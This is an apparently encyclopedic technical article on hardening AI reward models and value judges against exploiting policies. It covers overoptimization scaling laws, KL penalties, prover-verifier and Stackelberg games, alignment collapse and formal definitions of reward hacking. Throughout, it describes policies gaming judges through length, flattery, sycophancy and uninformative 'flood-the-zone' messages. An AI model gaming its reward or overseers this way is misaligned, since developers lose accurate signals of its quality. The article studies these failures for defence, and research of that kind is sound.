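# Hardening AI value judges against the policies that exploit them

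## Value judges and the policies trained against them

A value judge is a language model that scores outputs by how far people would approve of them on reflection. Developers can use the score to train a second model, the policy. The policy produces answers or plans, the judge scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the judge only approximates what people would approve of, a policy trained hard enough on the score tends to produce outputs that the judge rates highly and people would not. Such an output is an exploit. Hardening means any change to the judge, or to the score taken from it, that makes exploits rarer or harder to find. It is an open question whether hardening can produce a judge that no policy exploits, or only an endless cycle of exploits and repairs.

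### What the judge is meant to track

A value judge's target is idealized approval, meaning what people would approve of if they were better informed and had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this idea in 2004 as "extrapolated volition", which *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) summarizes as the values we would hold with better information, more rationality and more time to deliberate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down directly.

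Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to make this idea precise. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) set out what was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without caveats. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. His *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be after idealized reflection.

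Nobody can carry out the reflection that these definitions call for, but a language model can guess how it would come out, and a learning algorithm can use that guess. In March 2023, Leike published a proposal along these lines on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with a subtitle about building towards Yudkowsky's ideal with language models.

Two objections came up early in online discussion. A commenter on *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* pointed out that a model trained to predict text predicts what people write, and that people make things up where nobody yet knows the answer. Asked for the verdict of wiser people, such a model may give a plausible fabrication. The second objection comes from *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, which considers training a model on people's scores of a fixed stock of described outcomes, drawn from fiction, news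 reports or a generator. No system is trying to fool the raters while they work, but the author points out that the next system to train on the resulting model will game it just as it would have gamed the people.

Nobody can observe idealized approval, so nobody has correct labels for it. Nearly all experiments therefore use judges of helpfulness, correctness or style, and their results apply to value judges by analogy.

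### Training the judge

The usual judge in those experiments is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that developers want to optimize for qualities such as the helpfulness of a response or the accuracy of a claim, which people can assess only by careful checking, so developers use a model that predicts the human verdict instead.

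People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale. The training data therefore consist of pairs, each with a record of which answer a person preferred. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

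P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The training loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. Each pair pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down in proportion to 1 − P, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly have little further effect.

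The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so a reward of 1.5 means only that an answer beats one with a reward of 0.5 about three times in four, not that it is good. More importantly, the loss constrains the judge only on answers like those in the data, and elsewhere the score is extrapolation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) observes that modern networks typically extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the estimated reward for extreme inputs goes towards plus or minus infinity.

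Some developers replace human preference pairs with preferences from another language model, which makes labels cheaper. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy then optimizes a compressed version of one model's approximation of human values, and the reward inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. The same problem applies to a value judge from the start, because its judgments already come from a model.

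### Training the policy

The policy begins as an ordinary language model, and reinforcement learning shifts its outputs towards those with high reward. Developers usually add a charge for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here in units called nats. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the starting policy seldom gave. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty per nat.

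The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this form in some of its experiments. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, then at λ = 1 the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, at a KL of 0.11 nats. At λ = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time, at a KL of 0.60 nats.

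Under the same formula, an exploit that the starting policy would produce once in a million tries stays rare if the judge overrates it slightly. If the judge overrates it by 14λ, its probability relative to ordinary answers grows by a factor of about 1.2 million, and it displaces many of them. The penalty therefore protects against rare exploits that the judge overrates slightly, but fails when the judge's errors are large compared with λ.

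### Overoptimization

Training against a fixed judge usually works well at first. Then the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality it is meant to track starts to fall. This stage is called overoptimization. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. Leike and colleagues reproduced an early case from Atari games. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch; the reward climbed while the actual game score plummeted.

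Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized against the small models while tracking the gold score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest.

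With d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d).

The constant α governs the early rise and β the downward bend, and both depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers acknowledged that the second formula cannot hold close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended n to 60,000, about 10 nats.

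β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More data helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one of 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed where the policy ended up on the curve of gold score against distance, but it did not raise the curve. The researchers warned that this finding might be sensitive to the training settings.

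Random noise in the judge's score would not by itself make the true score fall. If the judge's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high judge scores would still raise the true score, by half as much as the judge's score if noise and truth varied equally. Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline needs another cause, and thought it mostly came from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They interpreted β as mainly reflecting this kind of failure. On that view, hardening has to reduce β.

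They also noted two limits of their setup that matter for value judges. First, their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that can. Second, the gold model in their experiments was right by definition. With real people there is also a gap between the label a person gives and what the person actually wants, which the experiments could not measure. For idealized approval, that gap may well be larger than the one they measured.

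Later work has mostly found similar curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted when GPT-4's verdicts were used as the true score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, which is some evidence against patching known weaknesses one at a time. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a short write-up of a side experiment, is closer to using a language model as a judge. It reports that optimizing too hard against language models' judgments of what good reasoning looks like can lower the share of reasoning that is correct.

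What Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly was the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose a law for it. In their model each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with spread σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain in true score cannot exceed roughly

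σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)}).

The budget and the data each set a ceiling, and the lower one applies. Moving further from the starting policy helps up to about log(pM) nats; beyond that, the policy risks overoptimizing. Experiments tested the data term using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and judges of up to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable true score closely followed √log M (R² of 0.992 for the smallest judge), though log M fitted almost as well. That 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%.

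If the law holds, robustness requires a great many labels. The experiments tested only selection among the starting policy's own answers, without human preferences or actual policy training. The proof also assumes that someone chose the comparisons in advance, without knowing the true scores. Hardening instead collects labels where the judge has just failed. Such labels may help far more than the law implies, and the paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

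### Hardening and its two possible ends

The idea of treating judge and policy as opponents predates language-model judges. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the reward function could itself be an agent, which would search for situations that the trained system claims are good but a human would label bad. They added that this agent would have to be, in some sense, more powerful than the trained system.

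In 2018, Leike and colleagues made a more detailed proposal to train agents that look for weaknesses in the reward model, as a red team looks for holes in an organization's security. The user would review what the agents found and add it to the training data. The proposal drew on adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs constructed to fool it, which was then the most effective known defence for neural networks in general. They warned that even if the method fixed the problem, it "might push the data requirements beyond affordable limits". They described whether better reward models can overcome such gaming in practice as arguably one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

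Current proposals harden a judge in four ways. Relabeling collects outputs that fooled the judge, corrects their labels, and retrains the judge on them. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties combine several judges, or lower the score where the judges disagree, on the assumption that an exploit that works on one judge will seldom work on all of them. Alternating training updates the judge and the policy in turn, so the judge keeps learning from the policy's current outputs. Latent adversarial training trains the judge to score correctly despite the most harmful changes to its internal activations that the trainer can find. The first three already appear in some form in the 2018 paper.

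Gao and colleagues made an early estimate of the gain from alternating training. If the distance d is split into k equal legs, each with a freshly trained reward model, and α and β stay the same throughout, the true score ends up β d log k higher than in a run with a single reward model. At a fixed distance, going from 10 rounds to 100 therefore adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. If the distance can grow, the same formula puts the peak k times further out and k times higher, but the peak never disappears. Keeping α and β constant assumes that each new judge is as sound around the current policy as the first judge was around the starting one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail above some number of rounds but did not know what that number was.

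If training converges, the judge's exploitable set (all its exploits, whether or not anyone has found them) shrinks each round until further training on the judge's score no longer lowers the true score. In an arms race, every retrained judge has new exploits, the policy finds them, and the labeling never stops. The two can be hard to tell apart from inside a training run. In a survey, Wang and colleagues hypothesize, without measuring it, that a judge and policy adapting to each other often settle on shared blind spots. Such a run would look finished because nothing in it detects the remaining errors. Convergence has to mean agreement with the true score, which can only be checked from outside the training loop.

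Several kinds of evidence bear on which end is more likely. Aouad and colleagues' proof sets a ceiling that holds for every policy in their model, but it leaves open whether real judges resemble the model. Controlled experiments with a gold reward model can vary one thing at a time and measure the true score directly. However, they seldom run for many rounds, and the "true" score is itself another network's output. Older records from image classifiers, Go programs and text filters cover years of attack and repair, though mistakes in those fields are comparatively easy to recognize, which often won't be the case with idealized approval. Companies' retraining of reward models in production involves real users and strong policies, but it is weak evidence about causes because a new release tends to change many things at once.

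## Theory: judge and policy as players in a game

Game theory gives "convergence" and "arms race" exact meanings. It treats the judge and the policy as players, only in the sense that each has adjustable weights and an objective, and how well each does depends on the other's weights. An equilibrium is a pair of weight settings, one for each player, where neither can do better on its objective by changing only its own weights. A training run that converges has usually ended near an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be good. In one of those described below, the judge ignores the policy altogether. In another, the policy's outputs are worthless and the judge correctly scores them as worthless.

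### The judge's worst error

Let r_φ(y) be the score that a judge with weights φ gives an output y, and U(y) the true score. Let Π be the set of policies that training could reach, for example all those within a certain KL distance of the starting policy. The judge that is hardest to exploit solves

min over φ, max over π in Π, of | E_π[ r_φ(y) − U(y) ] |,

where E_π is the average over the outputs of policy π. For a given judge, the inner part finds the policy whose outputs the judge gets most wrong on average. The outer part picks the judge for which this worst error is smallest. Ordinary reward-model training minimizes only the average error over a fixed stock of answers.

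The worst error, ε, limits the damage from any amount of optimization within Π. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average judge score and π* the policy with the highest average true score. Then

U(π̂) ≥ r(π̂) − ε ≥ r(π*) − ε ≥ U(π*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the judge's average error is at most ε for every policy in Π, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest judge score. Training against a judge whose worst error is 0.1 therefore loses at most 0.2 in true score compared with the best policy in Π. A small error averaged across policies gives no such guarantee. The guarantee also covers only policies in Π. A larger KL budget adds policies to Π, so a judge that was safe under a smaller budget may be exploitable under the larger one.

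This formula contains the true score, which nobody can observe for idealized approval. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, describe a min-max game that does without it. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert whose reward function is unknown. The classical version picks the policy that does best against the least favorable reward function f in some class R:

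min over π, max over f in R, of ( E_expert[f] − E_π[f] ).

If the true reward function belongs to R, the true gap between expert and policy cannot exceed this worst-case gap, so a policy with a small worst-case gap is safe even if no one knows the true function. This approach requires expert behavior to compare against. Developers could show a value judge examples of outcomes that people have approved of, but they have no expert who already produces the outcomes that better-informed people would choose.

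### Two exploits and one guard

Suppose a policy can exploit a judge in two ways, excess length and flattery, and the judge can guard against only one at a time. The policy picks one exploit and gains 1 if the judge has left it unguarded and 0 otherwise.

| | Policy uses length | Policy uses flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Judge guards length | 0 | 1 |
| Judge guards flattery | 1 | 0 |

If the judge guards against exploiting length, the policy's best response is flattery. The judge's best response is then to guard against flattery, which lets the policy exploit length again, and the judge goes back to guarding against that. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one side can always gain by switching, so a training loop that computes best responses in turn cycles forever. A developer who tested each new judge on the exploit that fooled the last one would see complete success in every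 round, and the cycle would look like steady progress.

The game does have an equilibrium if the players may randomize. Suppose the judge guards length with probability p and flattery otherwise. Length then succeeds with probability 1 − p and flattery with probability p, and the policy uses whichever is more likely to succeed. The judge does best at p = ½, where the policy succeeds half the time with either exploit. If the judge could guard both exploits at once, the policy would gain nothing. More generally, if there are n equally profitable exploits and the judge randomizes evenly over which g to guard, the policy succeeds in a fraction 1 − g/n of attempts, or one in ten when the judge can guard nine exploits out of ten.

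Now suppose the policy can also give a good honest answer that reliably scores 0.6. Against the randomizing judge, each exploit scores only 0.5 on average, so the policy does better by answering honestly, even though the judge hasn't permanently closed either exploit. A judge with exploits can therefore still be safe to train against, as long as every exploit scores lower on average than good work. This requires the judge to actually randomize, but a reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time. Developers would have to pick one of several judges at random for each output, and the policy would then learn from their average. Guarding against length one month and flattery the next would not work, because the policy can adapt within the month.

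### When the judge moves first

In the two-exploit game, the order of moves decides who wins. If the judge must commit openly to guarding one exploit, the policy uses the other and always succeeds. If the policy commits first, the judge guards against its choice and the policy always fails. Games of this kind, in which a leader commits and a follower responds, are Stackelberg games. With J for the policy's objective and L for the judge's loss, the two orders are

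judge leads: min over φ of L(π*(φ), φ), where π*(φ) is the policy that maximizes J(π, φ);

policy leads: max over π of J(π, φ*(π)), where φ*(π) is the judge that minimizes L(π, φ).

The leader picks its best move knowing how the follower will respond. When a policy is trained against a frozen judge, the judge moves first, but it is not a leader in this sense because its developers fit its weights to old data without considering how the policy would respond.

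*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) works out which orders of play produce a judge that cannot be fooled. The judge is a verifier that answers yes-or-no questions using messages from a more powerful prover. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send coordinates, and the verifier learns to check that spot. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no, which for a judge means having no exploits.

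The players can choose their weights before or after learning the particular question, which makes eight possible orders, but only two work fully.

| Order of moves | Is every sound and complete verifier an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first; question and prover's choice follow, in either order (2 orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
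| Both commit at once, then the question arrives | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then the question arrives | No | No | Prover sends nothing informative |
| Question arrives before the verifier commits (4 orders) | No | No | Verifier hard-codes the answer |

If the verifier chooses its weights after the question is set, it can always output the correct answer to that question and never learn to check anything. If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, the prover sending noise and the verifier ignoring it is one equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone.

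When the prover leads, the game fails because the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing. The prover's loss on each question is −ln of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half the questions have the answer yes. If the prover reveals the truth, the verifier becomes certain, and the prover's loss is 0 on the yes questions but infinite on the others. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier stays at 50% and the loss is 0.69 on every question. Anil and colleagues named this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation strategy.

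When the verifier leads, every equilibrium has a sound and complete verifier. Any other verifier could lower its loss by switching to a sound and complete one, because the prover's best response would then be to send correct proofs. This assumes that training can reach such a verifier, which in the two-exploit game means a judge with room for both guards. Nobody has shown that a sound and complete judge of idealized approval exists. On two algorithmic tasks, Anil and colleagues report that the trained verifier remained hard to fool even after they froze it and optimized the prover's messages directly to convince it, while verifiers trained alongside a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

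Training for soundness can reduce answer quality. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* describes a "legibility tax", in which models trained in prover-verifier games answer less accurately than models trained only to be correct. It proposes training one model for correctness and then a second to translate the first model's solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

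Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, also make the reward the leader, but they assume that the developer knows the user's true utility U. They ask which reward r, limited to values between 0 and B, the developer should give the policy. The follower is the best policy under the KL penalty, with λ again the penalty per nat. Using U itself as the reward is usually not the best choice. In their example, the starting policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With λ = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer only to 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%, for an average utility of 1.69.

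The best reward gives the maximum, B, to every output whose utility is above the policy's average and 0 to every output below it. This is because raising the reward of one output shifts probability towards it, which raises the average utility exactly when that output is better than the current average. The threshold is the average utility that the policy reaches under this same reward. In the example it is 1.69, which lies between the utilities of the two answers.

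For hardening, the useful part of this scheme is probably its cap on how much an output's probability can grow. Under the threshold reward, the limit is a factor of e^(B/λ), which is about 20 when B = 3λ. The once-in-a-million exploit described earlier then stays below about 20 in a million, however much the judge overrates it. The drawback is that an output the judge overrates only slightly can cross the threshold and get the full reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues found the sharp threshold too sensitive in practice and replaced it with a smooth curve.

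The smooth version achieved the highest average reward in all four test settings when used to steer models' word choices as they wrote, without retraining. GPT-4 rated its answers as good as or better than those from the unshaped reward in 66.8% of comparisons, but that figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. More importantly for value judges, the theory assumes the learned reward model is correct. It corrects for the starting policy's bias, but its only protection against errors in the judge is the cap.

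Sikchi and colleagues tried both orders on simulated robots. When the reward led, the reward model changed slowly and trained on comparisons with every earlier policy. When the policy led, the reward model trained almost to convergence on comparisons with only the current policy, and then the policy took a few steps. They changed the task after 100,000 steps of teaching a one-legged robot to hop. When they reversed the direction of hopping, the policy-led version adapted faster, because the other had to unlearn its old comparisons. When they made the robot 20% heavier, the reward-led version adapted faster, because its reward model had learned a broader range of good behavior. A judge trained on comparisons with many past policies may likewise keep resisting old exploits but adapt slowly to a corrected standard, though a single simulated robot is thin evidence for that.

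They also cite proofs that, with smooth objectives, Stackelberg updates cycle less than simultaneous ones. But stopping the cycle doesn't necessarily help the judge. In the two-exploit game, a judge that always guards against the same exploit ends the cycle but loses every time, whereas it would lose only half the time by randomizing.

### When the policy moves first

In alternating training, the judge's next weights depend on what the policy does now. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) models this as a game in which the policy leads and the judge follows. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward model fitted to people's preferences.) The paper shows that standard training ignores part of the policy's effect on its own future score.

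Let θ be the policy's weights, φ the judge's, and φ*(θ) the weights that the judge would have after full retraining on outputs from θ. The quantity a foresighted policy would maximize is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), its score from the retrained judge minus the KL penalty. Changing θ affects F in two ways, directly and through the judge. With subscripts for derivatives, the chain rule gives

dF/dθ = J_θ + J_φ · dφ*/dθ.

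To find how the judge's weights respond, note that φ*(θ) minimizes the judge's loss, so L_φ = 0 there for every θ. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ gives

L_φθ + L_φφ · dφ*/dθ = 0, and so dφ*/dθ = −L_φφ⁻¹ L_φθ.

Substituting this into the first equation splits the gradient in two:

dF/dθ = J_θ − J_φ L_φφ⁻¹ L_φθ.

The first term, J_θ, is the usual policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. Standard training leaves out the second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term.

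An example with one number for each player, simpler than any in their paper, shows how much the missing term can matter. Let the output be a single number θ, which we can think of as the length of an answer. Its true score is θ(4 − θ), which rises to 4 at θ = 2 and falls back to 0 at θ = 4. The judge can only multiply the output by a weight φ, so its score is φθ. Retrained on the current output, it settles at φ = 4 − θ and scores that output correctly. The usual gradient is the judge's slope, 4 − θ, which stays positive until θ = 4, so a policy that follows it climbs past the best length and stops where the true score is zero. The steering term is −θ, and adding it gives 4 − 2θ, which reaches zero at θ = 2, the true peak. The policy overshoots without the steering term because it follows the judge's straight-line extrapolation to slightly longer outputs, which is wrong even though the judge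 scores the current output correctly in every round.

Gauthier and colleagues call the general problem alignment collapse and describe two ways it happens. In the first, retraining on exploitative outputs reinforces the errors that the policy is exploiting. In the second, retraining corrects the error, but by then the policy has moved to a region where the judge is still poorly calibrated. This second way resembles the cycle in the two-exploit game. They also prove a version of the collapse for a judge whose score is linear in the output, in which the policy overshoots the best point it could reach and stays there.

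The steering term can also be written as an adjustment to the reward of each output:

adjusted reward = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩.

Here I(y) is the influence of y, or how the judge's weights would shift if y counted slightly more in its training data. The vector g is the direction in weight space that raises the judge's average score for the policy's outputs. An output loses reward if training the judge on it would lower the policy's scores. Training on correct labels lowers the scores of overrated outputs, so a foresighted policy tends to avoid producing them.

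This is compatible with Anil and colleagues' finding that letting the prover lead ruins the game, because the leaders in the two games can change different things. In Anil's game, the correct answer is fixed, so a prover rewarded for a "yes" can only influence what the verifier believes. The policy in Gauthier's game writes the output being judged, so if the retrained judge will score it accurately, the best way to get a high score is to write something better. A policy trained against a value judge can both propose better outcomes and present poor ones more persuasively.

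Foresight therefore makes the outcome depend more on the labels and less on the judge. F(θ) is the score after retraining, which approximates the labels on the policy's own outputs, so if those labels are wrong in a predictable way, a foresighted policy will exploit the labelers. The exact steering term is also a concern. It counts an output's influence on the judge's scores for all of the policy's outputs, so in principle it rewards outputs that would make the retrained judge score the policy's other outputs higher. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, telling the judge or the user what they like to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its judge into overrating it.

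### The foresighted correction and its tests

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's reward, multiplied by a constant γ. The exact term requires inverting L_φφ, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the judge, which is impossible for large models. They therefore replace the inverse with the identity matrix and keep only each output's influence on its own score. With a squared-error loss, the correction becomes

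−(r(y) − U(y)) × ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how strongly the score of y responds to changes in the judge's weights. Overrated outputs lose reward and underrated ones gain it. This simplification also removes the incentive to make the judge generous elsewhere, since an output's influence on other scores no longer counts.

The formula still contains the true score U. A developer who knew U for every output could train the policy on it directly, without a judge. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a "lookahead" version that uses the change in an output's score between the last two versions of the judge, r_t(y) − r_(t−1)(y). If retraining has just lowered an output's score, the judge had probably been overrating it. They derive corrections of the same form for judges trained on preference pairs.

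The main controlled test used outputs made of 10 numbers. The true score peaked at 10 at a target point and fell smoothly with distance from it. The judge was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new outputs, and the judge trained on the latest 50. The standard policy moved towards the target at first and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged close to the peak. This result held across five random seeds. The test used the version of the correction that has access to the true score, so it shows that the missing term matters, but not that it can be estimated in practice.

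Increasing the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units also largely eliminated the collapse under standard training, without any foresight. Keeping every past output in the judge's training data helped a good deal too. The capacity result matches the two-exploit game, where a judge with room for both guards needs no clever strategy. But the truth in this test was a single smooth hill, which a network of that size can easily represent. The capacity needed to represent idealized approval is unknown.

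The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as the policy. A frozen copy of it served as the oracle, the source of true scores. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, the selection rule picked one, and both policy and judge trained on it. Standard training picked the answer with the highest judge score, while the corrected versions added their correction to that score before picking. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions.

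| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with oracle scores vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with oracle scores vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result matters most for practice, but it is weak. Almost half of its comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win brings its win rate down to 52.5%. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each policy was also trained only once, with one random seed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from luck in training. However, the lookahead estimate agreed with the oracle in 93% of cases about whether the judge was overrating or underrating an answer. All three policies scored about 49% on a general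 knowledge benchmark, so the correction does not seem to have made the policies less capable.

The larger gain in truthfulness, with oracle scores, may instead have come from keeping the policy from drifting. The oracle's "true score" was the likelihood that the frozen model, which was also the policy's starting point, assigned to the text. A correction that pulls the policy towards text with high likelihood under that model works partly like a KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained policies only with one another, so their results do not show whether any of them beat the untrained model.

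The mathematics also has a gap. The derivation requires the judge's loss to be strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that retraining leads to one definite set of weights. Gauthier and colleagues checked this condition at 81 points along a training run in the 10-dimensional problem, and it failed at all of them. They also found that the simplified steering term pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. That supports the simplification, but it can't confirm the formula where its assumption fails, because both versions come from that formula.

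The assumption came closer to holding in the language-model test because the researchers froze the whole judge except its final layer, and fitting a single linear layer to preference pairs is a convex problem. But freezing the rest also left the judge little capacity to learn, and their smaller experiments had shown the worst collapse under that condition. A judge that developers retrain in full might collapse less often, but the theory would describe it less well.

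The experiment ran on a laptop in about ten hours, with answers of at most 32 tokens during training, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept. In every version, including the lookahead one, the oracle supplied all the judge's training labels. The lookahead method avoids using the oracle only when choosing among the policy's answers, and it works because retraining on correct labels has already moved the judge's scores in the right direction. No such oracle exists for idealized approval, and if the retraining labels were wrong, the lookahead correction would push the policy towards the same mistakes.

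## Theory: whether repeated patching can end

Each round of hardening removes some of a judge's exploits. If enough rounds could remove them all, patching would eventually end. If they only make exploits rarer, a policy that searches harder can still find the ones that remain. Which of these is true depends partly on how strictly one defines an exploit.

### Judges with no exploits at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a very strict definition. Write J_r(π) for the average score that the judge gives to the outputs of policy π, and J_U(π) for their average true score. The judge is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

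J_r(π) < J_r(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′).

Training could then move from π to π′ and raise the judge's score while the outputs got worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the judge is unhackable. A judge that gives every output the same score is unhackable, but a policy can learn nothing from it.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that reward while being worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

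This result changes if the robot can randomize. For example, if the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the attic gets a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic half the time, gets a reward of 0.5 but is worth 1.5, so the worse robot gets the higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which means that around some policy it includes every sufficiently small change in the action probabilities. Under those conditions, an unhackable judge that does not score all the policies equally must rank them exactly as the true score does. This is because a policy's average score is a sum of rewards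 weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, and two such sums that never disagree in an open region must produce the same ranking. The theorem still applies when only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered, because those sets contain open sets too.

For a judge of single outputs, the condition amounts to r = a + bU with b positive, so ranking every output correctly is not enough. Suppose three outputs have true scores of 0, 1 and 3, and the judge gives them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the worst and best outputs equally often averages 1.5 on both scores. A policy that always gives the middle output has a true score of 1 but a judge score of 2. The judge is hackable because it scores the second policy higher even though that policy is worse.

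But the policy that scores highest under that judge always gives the best output, so the judge is harmless in that important respect. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every disagreement, including tiny ones and ones that training would probably never meet. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that for any finite set of policies (with at least two that behave differently) there is always a useful unhackable judge that ranks the policies differently from the true score. Strictly speaking, this result covers real networks, which can represent only finitely many policies because they have a fixed number of weights stored at limited precision. But the result doesn't help much in practice, because the proof builds the judge from the true score.

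*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker test, under which a reward is hackable only if its best policy has a lower true score than the starting policy. The judge with scores of 0, 2 and 3 passes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a reward repaired by its method also passes. Patching can therefore end by this standard, but the standard is low. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the true score does not fall back to its starting value until the policy is twice as far from the starting policy as it was at the peak, so a policy could lose most of its gains and still pass.

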